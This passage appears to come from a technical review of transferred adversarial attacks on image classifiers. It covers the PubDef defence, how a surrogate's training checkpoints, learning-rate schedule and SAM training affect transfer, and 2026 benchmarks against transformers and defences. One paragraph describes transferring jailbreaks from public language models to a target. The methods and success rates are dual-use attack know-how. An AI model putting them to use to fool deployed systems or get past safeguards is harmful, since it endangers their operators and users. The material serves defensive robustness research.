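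Sitawarin and colleagues also tried training the target model so that its gradients point in different directions from those of the public models, since perturbations may transfer because the gradients of separate models align. This worked far worse than training on the perturbations themselves. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on gradient alignment kept only 49.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 86.1%.

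### Results under transferred attacks

The test combined the 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, including the input-diversity and translation-invariant attacks that had caused much of the accuracy loss in the ensemble-trained networks. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
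|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network with the same architecture | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef's clean accuracy nearly matches the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and is about five points lower on CIFAR-100. It is well above the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy on all three datasets.

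PubDef's leads under attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are less certain, because the adversarially trained networks in those comparisons also seem to be among the 24 attack sources. For example, the ImageNet baseline is a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and so is one of the attack sources. If they are the same network, its 36.2% accuracy was probably measured under a direct attack, while PubDef faced only transferred attacks.

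*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a rough check. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, LGV, a strong transferred attack, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network but only 2.17% against a defence from the same 2020 work by Salman and colleagues. Using robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 points across the paper's attacks and targets. If a network with 63.0% clean accuracy lost two to nine points under attack, it would keep about 54% to 61%, close to PubDef's 63.0%. PubDef's main advantage on ImageNet may therefore be its clean accuracy.

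The CIFAR-10 baseline doesn't appear among the sources, so the 20-point lead there is more reliable.

The metric also has the same weakness as $A_w$ in gray-box training, because it averages over images before picking the strongest attack. The threat model allows an attacker to submit more than one perturbed input, so one who tried several combinations on each image could push accuracy below 88.6%.

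### Sources and attacks not used in training

PubDef trains only on PGD perturbations from three or four source models, so it never trains on at least 260 of the combinations of source model and attack. Its worst accuracy on the training combinations was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. Across all combinations, the worst accuracy was 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower. Perturbations made on several sources at once were no stronger, and the strongest of 33 such attacks left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This fits the later benchmark *TransferBench*, in which attacks that combine several surrogates failed to generalize to harder settings.

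Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred perturbations generalize so well because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible perturbations. For three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations from each of the two groups of adversarially trained models. But each group has only four models, which gives 44 perturbations per image, so the number of dimensions was bound to be small. Perturbations from different ordinary models had little in common (an average cosine similarity of 0.04), and the researchers acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover this group.

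The small losses on new combinations also depend on choosing good sources. When Sitawarin and colleagues picked a random model from each group, accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 77.3%. When they picked four random sources without regard to group, it averaged 62.9%, below the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they had also used attacks from the whole pool to decide which source to replace, so the other models weren't completely unseen. Attacks from a newly published model trained in a fifth way could reduce accuracy as much as leaving out a group did in the ablation, at least until the defender retrains.

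### Direct and query-based attacks

PubDef's 0% accuracy under direct PGD means that harmful perturbations exist near practically every image. Training only made the network resist the ones that known attacks find on public models. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 264 perturbations can span at most 264 dimensions of that space. PGD computed on the target can search all 3,072 dimensions. The adversarially trained networks have to resist perturbations in every direction, which helps explain their lower clean accuracy.

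Query-based attacks, which don't need the parameters, also succeed much more often against PubDef than against an adversarially trained network. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square, the part of AutoAttack that needs only output scores. In the last three rows, the operator also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, an existing defence against query-based attacks.

| Network | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
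|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise added to defend against queries, PubDef does slightly better than the adversarially trained network under both attacks. But the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points, which cuts its lead on clean images from 10.8 points to 3.9.

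PubDef remains vulnerable to query attacks even when it returns only labels. On CIFAR-10, an attack using 1,000 queries and only the predicted labels needed an average pixel change of 0.047 to fool PubDef, compared with 0.028 for the ordinary network and 0.154 for the adversarially trained one.

Detecting suspicious queries may work less well than the threat model assumes. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four detection systems, including Blacklight, which Sitawarin and colleagues cite as an example, against attacks that adapt to such detection. For each system, at least one attack had a 99% success rate. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues list better defences against sophisticated query-based attacks as future work.

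### Is the threat model realistic?

Several later researchers also think that transferred attacks deserve their own defences. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) calls them the most realistic kind, since companies usually guard their models' parameters closely and can limit queries. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) objects that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 76% to 64% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet even with a small perturbation budget. The network it proposes makes random predictions unless the operator adds a fixed pattern to the image and, like PubDef, is designed to resist only transferred attacks.

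An online service that would never accept such a loss of accuracy often has no practical alternative to PubDef except no defence at all, and an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest transferred attack was 0%. PubDef makes the easiest attack much harder with little loss of accuracy, which is a good reason to use it even if a determined attacker can get around it.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do so. If the model runs on users' devices, people can extract its parameters. A well-funded attacker can also collect data, label it by querying the target, and train a private surrogate. The paper tested only perturbations that limit the change to each pixel, and none of its 11 attack algorithms is newer than 2022. No one seems to have published a successful attack on PubDef within its threat model since then, but no one seems to have published tests against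 newer transferred attacks either.

Across nine attacks and 181 models, Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers do better when the surrogate and the target are either both defended or both undefended. PubDef trains against attacks from both kinds of surrogate, so choosing one kind over the other shouldn't help an attacker much. A surrogate trained with PubDef itself might help more, because it would share the target's training sources and perhaps its remaining weaknesses.

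Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found this kind of problem in purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. Perturbations optimized through one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of only 4/255. They didn't test PubDef, but it would be simple to run the same experiment with two PubDef networks. If the perturbations transferred well, attackers could use any publicly released PubDef network as a strong surrogate and stay within the threat model.

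*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threat model for language models. The attacker searches any public model for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give unsafe answers, and then tries them on the target. AnchorRep changes the target's internal representations of harmful prompts so that they differ from another model's. At most 1.1% of transferred jailbreaks succeeded against the five defended models. Unlike PubDef, AnchorRep also gave some protection against direct attacks, lowering their success rate in 21 of 25 tests. But direct attacks on the model's internal representation of the input words still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

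## Early checkpoints as sources of transferred attacks

PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who train their own surrogates. Those attackers have to choose which checkpoint of the surrogate to attack. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) found that a checkpoint from about a third of the way through training works far better than the most accurate one, even though the most accurate one should behave most like a well-trained target. Other researchers have since tested several explanations and built stronger attacks from dozens of checkpoints at once.

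### Half-trained and finished surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi studied an attacker who can't query the target and doesn't know its architecture. They trained surrogates with five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs each and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. For each surrogate, the "finished" version was the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89. The targets had the same five architectures but came from separate training runs, whereas in gray-box training and ATTA the checkpoints came from the target's own run.

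In the first experiment, the surrogate and the target were both ResNet-18s, and Miller and Vosoughi tested attacks from every third epoch of the surrogate on every third epoch of the target. Surrogate checkpoints from about epochs 20 to 40 produced the best attacks on almost every target checkpoint, including those from other epochs.

They then attacked finished targets with all five architectures:

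| Target | MI-FGSM, finished surrogate | MI-FGSM, early surrogate | I-FGSM, finished surrogate | I-FGSM, early surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| SENet-18 | 16.0% | 2.2% | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.8% | 2.7% | 22.4% | 2.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.6% | 5.6% | 35.4% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 2.2% | 21.6% | 2.1% |

*Accuracy of CIFAR-10 targets under attacks computed on a ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), from Miller and Vosoughi.*

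The DenseNet-121 classified 95.6% of unperturbed images correctly. If a direct attack would reduce its accuracy to zero, the transfer ratio under MI-FGSM is 0.83 with the finished surrogate and 0.98 with the early one. The early surrogate's attack therefore reduces accuracy almost as much as a direct attack would, even though the surrogate's architecture differs from the DenseNet's.

Adding momentum to the attack makes almost no difference when the surrogate is an early ResNet-18, but it lowers the targets' accuracy by another 4 to 9 points when the surrogate is the fully trained one. An early ResNet-18 therefore seems to have fewer of the surrogate-specific peaks in the loss that momentum helps an attack escape.

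Changing the checkpoint also helped more than changing the attack. The strongest existing method that Miller and Vosoughi tested adjusts a perturbation using the surrogate's internal layers. It left the DenseNet-121 with 9.4% accuracy when they ran it on the fully trained surrogate.

They chose the best epoch by looking at the results on the targets, which a real attacker couldn't do. This probably matters little, because for every attack except one, the same epoch worked best against all the targets, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

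The effect also appeared on ImageNet, though it was usually smaller. Adversarial examples from an early DenseNet-121 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for examples from the finished DenseNet-121. When ResNet-18 was the surrogate and DenseNet-121 the target, the early checkpoint reduced accuracy to 12.6% and the finished one to 15.1%. MobileNetV2 was the exception, as its finished version was a slightly better surrogate than its early version against three of the five ImageNet targets. It also showed the smallest effect on CIFAR-10.

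For ordinary networks, an early checkpoint of a different architecture can be a more dangerous surrogate than a fully trained copy of the target. This matters for robustness testing because evaluators often treat an independently trained copy as the most dangerous surrogate.

### Robustly trained pairs

Miller and Vosoughi repeated the test with two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one as the surrogate and one as the target, and found that early checkpoints had no advantage. Both models had trained on FGSM examples with random starts and were fairly robust, keeping about 41% accuracy under a direct 20-step attack.

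Vivek, Mopuri and Venkatesh Babu had attributed the valley in their robustness plots to adversarial training, which they thought made models produce weak attacks. Miller and Vosoughi wrote that their result cast doubt on this conclusion. However, the robust pair is weak evidence against it, because the earlier claim was about single-step training that leads to gradient masking. If masking causes the valley, robust networks shouldn't have one, and both groups found that they don't.

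A better objection is that even ordinary networks, which had no adversarial training, produced weaker transferred attacks from their late checkpoints than from their early ones. A valley is therefore not enough to diagnose gradient masking, though masking could still make it deeper.

The robust pair is evidence against the broader claim that attacks get weaker over the course of *any* adversarial training. But it doesn't show how strong those attacks were to begin with, because there would also be no valley if a robust surrogate produced equally weak attacks at every epoch. The robust networks also trained for 45 epochs with a learning rate that rose and fell, while the ordinary surrogates trained for 90 epochs with two sudden cuts to the learning rate. Miller and Vosoughi's later tests suggest that the schedule affects when transfer peaks.

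Later comparisons disagree on whether robust or ordinary surrogates produce stronger transferred attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of ImageNet models more than ordinary surrogates did, at a budget of 16/255. But in tests by Fenaux and colleagues, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate did on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. The kind and strength of adversarial training may explain part of this disagreement, since surrogates trained on very small perturbations can be unusually good sources of attacks.

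### Robust features first?

One explanation for the success of early checkpoints is based on *features*, the patterns in an image that a network uses to classify it. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ assigns a number to each image. The feature is robust if it still predicts the label under the worst small perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

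A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but not on adversarially perturbed ones. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argued that networks learn mainly robust features early in training and non-robust ones later. They expected attacks on robust features to transfer better, which would make an early checkpoint a better surrogate. Zhang and Benz made the same argument with other colleagues in a separate paper that year.

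Benz and colleagues tested which features a network learns first by training it on images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. The network's predictions agreed most with the robust features in the first few epochs, when agreement peaked at about 80%, and this agreement then fell sharply. Agreement with the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it.

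The result depended on batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. Without it, the network followed the robust features throughout. Removing batch normalization also made surrogates more effective. On ImageNet, I-FGSM examples made with a ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 34.2% of images when the ResNet-50 had batch normalization and 72.1% when it did not. This fits the explanation, although batch normalization changes many other things about a network.

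Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested the explanation more directly and rejected it. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one designed to contain mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. Both surrogates produced their best attacks around epochs 50 and 100, and both got worse afterward. If the explanation were right, only attacks from the robust-feature surrogate should have weakened late in training, and attacks from the other should have become stronger.

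The reverse test used an ordinary surrogate and four targets trained on altered datasets, one with mostly robust features and three with non-robust ones. Attacks from the same surrogate epoch worked best against all four.

The second test is stronger evidence than the first because, according to Benz and colleagues, the non-robust dataset in the first test also contains robust features. In the second test, two of the targets were trained on images in which *only* the non-robust features were useful. Networks may still learn robust features first, as they did on the artificial images, but this doesn't seem to be why early checkpoints make better surrogates.

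### Gradient similarity and curvature

The first part of Miller and Vosoughi's two-part explanation is that early surrogates have gradients more like those of other networks. They measured this by computing the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients on unperturbed images throughout training. For all 25 pairs of surrogate and target, attacks were stronger at epochs with more similar gradients, with absolute correlations between 0.53 and 0.99.

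Gradient similarity rose sharply after epoch 30, when the attacks improved. But for many pairs it then stayed high until the end of training, even as the attacks got worse. So gradient similarity can explain why transfer improves, but not why transfer later declines.

The other part of their explanation is *curvature*, which measures how quickly the input gradient changes as the image changes. One can estimate it by moving the image a short distance $h$ in some direction $v$ and comparing the two gradients:

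$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+hv, y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|}{h}$$

If the surrogate's loss has low curvature, its gradient at the original image remains useful over more of the perturbation budget. When curvature is high, an iterative attack follows many small changes in the gradient's direction that the target's loss may not share.

Curvature was at a local minimum at the best intermediate epoch for every surrogate except MobileNetV2, which benefited least from early stopping. Momentum helped more at epochs with higher curvature (average correlation 0.86), which supports the idea that high curvature goes with more misleading peaks.

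Gradient similarity, curvature and the choice of surrogate architecture together accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. But these are correlations across training epochs, and many other properties of a network also change during training. Miller and Vosoughi didn't vary curvature alone to test whether it affects transfer.

### Simpler surrogates

Demontis and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to prefer simpler surrogates. Besides the size and alignment of the gradients, they identified a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. Suppose an attacker trained the same kind of surrogate many times, each time on a different dataset $\mathcal{D}$ drawn from the same source. The variability at an attacked image $x$ is the variance of the loss across these surrogates:

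$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{D}},x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{D}},x,y)\big]^2$$

where $\hat\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the parameters learned from $\mathcal{D}$. If the variance is large, the peak that an attack finds may exist only because of the particular images in one training set. Another model, even of the same kind, may have no peak there. Simpler models vary less, so a peak in one is more likely to exist in another.

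Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate images in the digit experiments. They made neural networks simpler by adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The simpler versions were typically better surrogates. They warned that complexity can only be compared within one learning algorithm, so the finding doesn't mean that a linear classifier should be a better surrogate than a neural network.

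Miller and Vosoughi cited this work as a reason to stop training early. A half-trained ResNet-18 has as many parameters as a finished one, but it may compute a simpler function because it hasn't fitted all the details of its training images. Their curvature measurements support this.

Simpler surrogates don't always produce attacks that transfer better. When Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates with more weight decay, the attacks transferred less well, and the best setting was the one used to train the targets. A surrogate can also be too small to learn the task properly, and its gradients are then of little use against an accurate target.

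### The learning rate

The clearest evidence about early checkpoints comes from changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Many training programs start with a high rate and divide it by ten at fixed epochs. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, cutting the rate at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, the best surrogate checkpoint was from between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut.

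They then trained five surrogates, cutting the learning rate once for each, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in transfer moved with the cut. It was about the same height each time except with the cut at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of rapid learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer improved and then levelled off without a peak.

This also helps explain which epochs gave the best checkpoints in Miller and Vosoughi's tests. They cut the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60, and with different initial rates, the best checkpoint came at epochs 30 to 35 or 60 to 65. When they used a rate that repeatedly rose and fell, transfer rose and fell with it. The effect was weaker with Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. "Early" is therefore slightly misleading, since a checkpoint from epoch 126 can be an excellent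 surrogate if the learning rate has just fallen.

Gubri and colleagues connect this to the *sharpness* of the loss, which measures how quickly the training loss rises when the parameters change, whereas Miller and Vosoughi's curvature concerns changes to the image. Sharpness dropped immediately after each cut in the learning rate, as transfer peaked, then slowly increased as transfer declined. They picture the loss as a narrow valley. At a high learning rate, the network takes such large steps that it bounces from one side to the other. After a cut, it descends towards the valley floor, but with more training it falls into a deep hole whose shape is specific to that network.

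If this picture is right, training that avoids sharp holes should produce good surrogates without early stopping. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to do this. It first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient from that worse point to update the original parameters:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

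Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. SAM normally uses a distance of about 0.05, but Gubri and colleagues got better surrogates with a much larger one (the paper gives both 0.3 and 0.4).

| Surrogate training | Success on ImageNet | Success on CIFAR-10 | Computation on ImageNet | Computation on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, finished | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, best checkpoint | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
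| Averaged parameters | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial, very small perturbations | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 | 8 |
| SAM, large distance | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 | 2 |

*Average I-FGSM success rate on ten targets from ResNet-50 surrogates with a budget of 4/255, from Gubri and colleagues. Computation is for training the surrogate, relative to ordinary training.*

Surrogates trained to completion with SAM beat the best ordinary checkpoint by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet. They were not more accurate classifiers; with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the large distance lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 67.9%. Stopping early takes little compute and improves the surrogate, especially on CIFAR-10, but training with SAM helps much more.

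The researchers changed the training method and measured the effect, which is better evidence than a correlation. But sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) affects more than sharpness, and flatness alone can't explain the success of attacks that combine many checkpoints.

### LGV: checkpoints from extra training

The year before that paper, *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) described an attack that uses checkpoints from *after* normal training. LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", trains a finished network for another ten epochs at a constant high learning rate, which moves the parameters out of the minimum where training ended. It saves four checkpoints per epoch, or 40 in all.

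The attack is I-FGSM with a different checkpoint at each step, in random order. Each step uses one gradient, so 50 steps take as much computation as 50 steps on a single network, and the comparison is fair apart from the extra training.

These are the attack's success rates against three of the eight ImageNet targets, with ResNet-50 surrogates and a budget of 4/255:

| Source of the gradients | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 |
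|---|---|---|---|
| One finished network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| Finished network with random noise in its parameters | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| Average of the 40 checkpoints' parameters | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| All 40 checkpoints, one per step | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% |

Using all 40 checkpoints also beat applying combinations of momentum, input diversity and two other methods to the finished network. But the extra training made the networks less accurate. Together, the 40 checkpoints classified 70.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the starting network.

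Attacks transferred less well from LGV's individual checkpoints, even though the checkpoints' loss was flatter than the starting network's. Averaging their parameters gave a network that was flatter still and a much better surrogate, but attacks using the full set of checkpoints transferred even better. So flatness helps, but much of LGV's effectiveness comes from the variety of its checkpoints.

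The kind of variety also matters, since random noise in the parameters helped much less than the differences between real checkpoints. The researchers also added those differences from one LGV run to the averaged parameters from another, independently trained network. Attacks from the resulting surrogate succeeded about 9 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks from the same network with random noise. Training at a high learning rate seems to vary the parameters in directions that are useful for attacks on other networks as well.

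### Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy gap

LGV needs extra training to produce its checkpoints. Li, He and colleagues showed in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training* (2025) that the checkpoints from one ordinary training run can work even better. They reason that a network first learns what is useful for the task in general, then increasingly learns details of its own training images. Many networks should share the general knowledge, so attacks on it should transfer.

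They judge how far a checkpoint has gone in the second direction by its *accuracy gap*, which is its accuracy on the training images minus its accuracy on validation images. Checkpoint $t$, with gap $G_t$, gets an importance of

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-kG_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{N} e^{-kG_s}}$$

where $N$ is the number of checkpoints and $k$ is 1. The program discards checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value, because a network that has barely started learning can also have a small gap. It then adds checkpoints in order of importance until their combined importance reaches 98%.

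If three checkpoints have gaps of 1, 2 and 5 percentage points, their importances are about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the program keeps the first two and drops the third. The paper doesn't state whether the gap is in percentage points or fractions, but it must be in percentage points. With fractions, all three checkpoints would have an importance of about a third, whereas Li and colleagues found that the top 40 checkpoints had nearly all of the importance.

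The attack uses the importances only to select checkpoints. At each step, I-FGSM averages the gradients of the selected checkpoints with equal weight.

On ImageNet, attacks built from the chosen ResNet-18 checkpoints fooled convolutional targets on 89.1% of images, compared with 80.8% for attacks built from checkpoints picked uniformly at random. Adding the least important checkpoints to the set weakened the attack.

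The accuracy gap usually widens after a cut in the learning rate, as the network starts to fit its training images more closely. The rule therefore probably favours checkpoints from before the cut, while Gubri and colleagues found the best single checkpoint just after it. The two may be compatible, because checkpoints from training at a high learning rate may be mediocre surrogates individually but strong ones together, as with LGV.

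### Results and computation

Li and colleagues compared their attack with LGV and with a conventional ensemble of four finished networks. The ensemble contained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Surrogates | Gradients per step | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
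| Four finished networks | 4 | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV from ResNet-18 | 40 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | about 40 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, random four per step | 4 | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 and a small transformer | not stated | 91.1% | 61.8% |

*Average I-FGSM success rates on ImageNet with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, from Li and colleagues.*

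In the headline comparison, 89.1% against 52.4%, the checkpoint attack uses far more computation than the four-network ensemble, with about 400 gradients per image over ten steps compared with 40. When Li and colleagues limited their attack to four random checkpoints per step, it still led by almost 30 points on convolutional targets. That comparison is much fairer, though it slightly favours the ensemble because Inception v3 takes more computation than ResNet-18.

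The checkpoint attack uses up to 40 different sets of parameters over its ten steps, while the ensemble reuses the same four. This variety may matter more than the number of gradients in each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that selects two of four networks at each step. It had an average success rate of 44.4% and took 3.1 minutes, compared with 45.2% and 5.4 minutes when every step used all four networks.

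The ensemble is also a poor match for the convolutional targets because half of its models are transformers. Checkpoints from the small transformer alone fooled those targets on only 40.7% of images. Li and colleagues didn't test an ensemble of four finished convolutional networks on ImageNet, so the 30-point lead combines the benefits of using checkpoints and of matching the targets' type of architecture.

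A closer comparison on CIFAR-10 used 40 finished convolutional networks, ten from each of four architectures. Attacks from this larger ensemble succeeded on 98.2% of images, compared with 91.7% for four networks and 99.9% for 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18. Most of the original 8-point lead therefore came from the number of surrogates. The checkpoints kept a small lead of 1.7 points, but the test couldn't have shown a large one because the 40 networks were already close to 100%.

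Checkpoints have a much clearer advantage in training compute. An attacker needs 40 training runs to produce 40 independent networks but only one to produce 40 checkpoints. The attacker doesn't need much data either. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with a surrogate trained on 5,000 images not used to train the target still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

Transformers were harder to fool from ResNet-18 checkpoints. These attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, less often than attacks from the four-network ensemble, even though they used ten times as many gradients. Other surrogates also had this weakness. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled a vision transformer on 32.2% of images. Li and colleagues raised their own success rate to 61.0% with the same surrogates by adding momentum and input diversity to the attack. Adding transformer checkpoints instead,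 without momentum or input diversity, had about the same effect.

None of these comparisons includes an ensemble of independently trained networks whose training was stopped early. Adding one could show whether the checkpoints work so well because they come from the right stage of training or because networks from a single run complement each other unusually well. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their attack with attacks from SAM-trained surrogates, which transfer well without a large ensemble.

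## How far transferred attacks reach across architectures and defences

Attacks that Li and colleagues built from ResNet-18 checkpoints fooled convolutional networks on 89.1% of images but transformers on only 33.3%. Gaps of this size are common, and two large studies from 2026 show where they arise. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues ran existing attacks against thirteen networks and defences under the same settings. Hanrui Wang and colleagues used stricter tests and concluded that the usual tests overstate how well attacks transfer.

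### The 2026 benchmark

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transferred attacks, partly because researchers often compare a new attack with weak competitors. Their benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten attack steps. Under these settings, several newer attacks did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM.

The table compares three of the attacks. The basic ensemble attack averages the predictions of four convolutional networks. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

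| Target | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 | Basic ensemble of four | OPS from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 32.2% | 90.6% |
| PiT (transformer) | 22.5% | 52.6% | 95.3% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 26.2% | 67.5% | 97.1% |
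| Swin (transformer) | 28.1% | 65.3% | 96.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% | 60.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 27.4% | 31.4% | 69.4% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 63.0% | 98.1% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% | 88.9% |

*Attack success rates from the benchmark. The ensemble consists of the first four networks, so its results on them are direct attacks, as are all three results on ResNet-50.*

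The last five rows list defences. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are designed to remove the perturbation before classification.

The benchmark gives the ensemble attack an average success rate of 66.8%, but this includes the four surrogates. On the other nine targets, the average is 52.2%.

The rates also include errors that have nothing to do with the attack. Over the set $A$ of perturbed images, the benchmark defines the success rate as

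$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x^{\text{adv}}\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{\text{adv}})\neq y\big]$$

This formula counts every wrong label, even if the target also mislabels the unperturbed image. Against the adversarially trained network, FGSM scores 40.0%, the weaker I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and no untargeted attack in the benchmark scores below 38.4%. The network probably mislabels close to 40% of the images without any attack, so the ensemble's score of 43.4% means it added only about four percentage points of error. By the same reasoning, it added about five points against randomized smoothing.

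The transformer ViT has a much lower floor, at 7.5%, so the attack accounts for most of the ensemble's 32.2% success rate. The attack had far less effect on the adversarially trained network than on ViT, even though the raw success rate was higher on that network.

### Different architectures

Adding three convolutional surrogates to the ResNet-50 more than doubled the success rate on ViT, from 14.5% to 32.2%, but the attack still failed on about two thirds of the images. Using a surrogate with an architecture like the target's can help more than adding several with a different architecture. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarial examples made on ordinary convolutional surrogates lowered a large vision transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to between 44% and 60%, while those made on a very small vision transformer lowered it to 33.9%.

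How well adversarial examples transfer between architectures also depends on the attack. OPS fooled ViT with 90.6% of the images it generated using a single ResNet-50, with the same budget as MI-FGSM. Attacks that average over many copies of an image take more computation, and Xiaosen Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much.

Even the 90.6% figure may not hold in general. When Hanrui Wang and colleagues ran OPS from a ResNet-50 against a vision transformer at the same budget, it succeeded on 65.0% of images. They counted only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Different versions of the networks may explain more. The benchmark recommends using the newest public ResNet parameters, because they were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

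### Robustly trained targets

Attacks can transfer poorly even between networks that share an architecture, because the way a network was trained can matter far more. Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested this with an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at a budget of 4/255. None of seven attacks run on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on more than 2.2% of images, while PGD computed directly on the robust network succeeded on 32.2%.

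Adversarial training also helps against larger perturbations. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates with a budget of 16/255 cut the average accuracy of eight ordinary ImageNet networks from 78.3% to 32.9%. Adversarially trained versions of the same architectures started lower, at 64.3%, but fell only to 48.1%.

### Purified inputs

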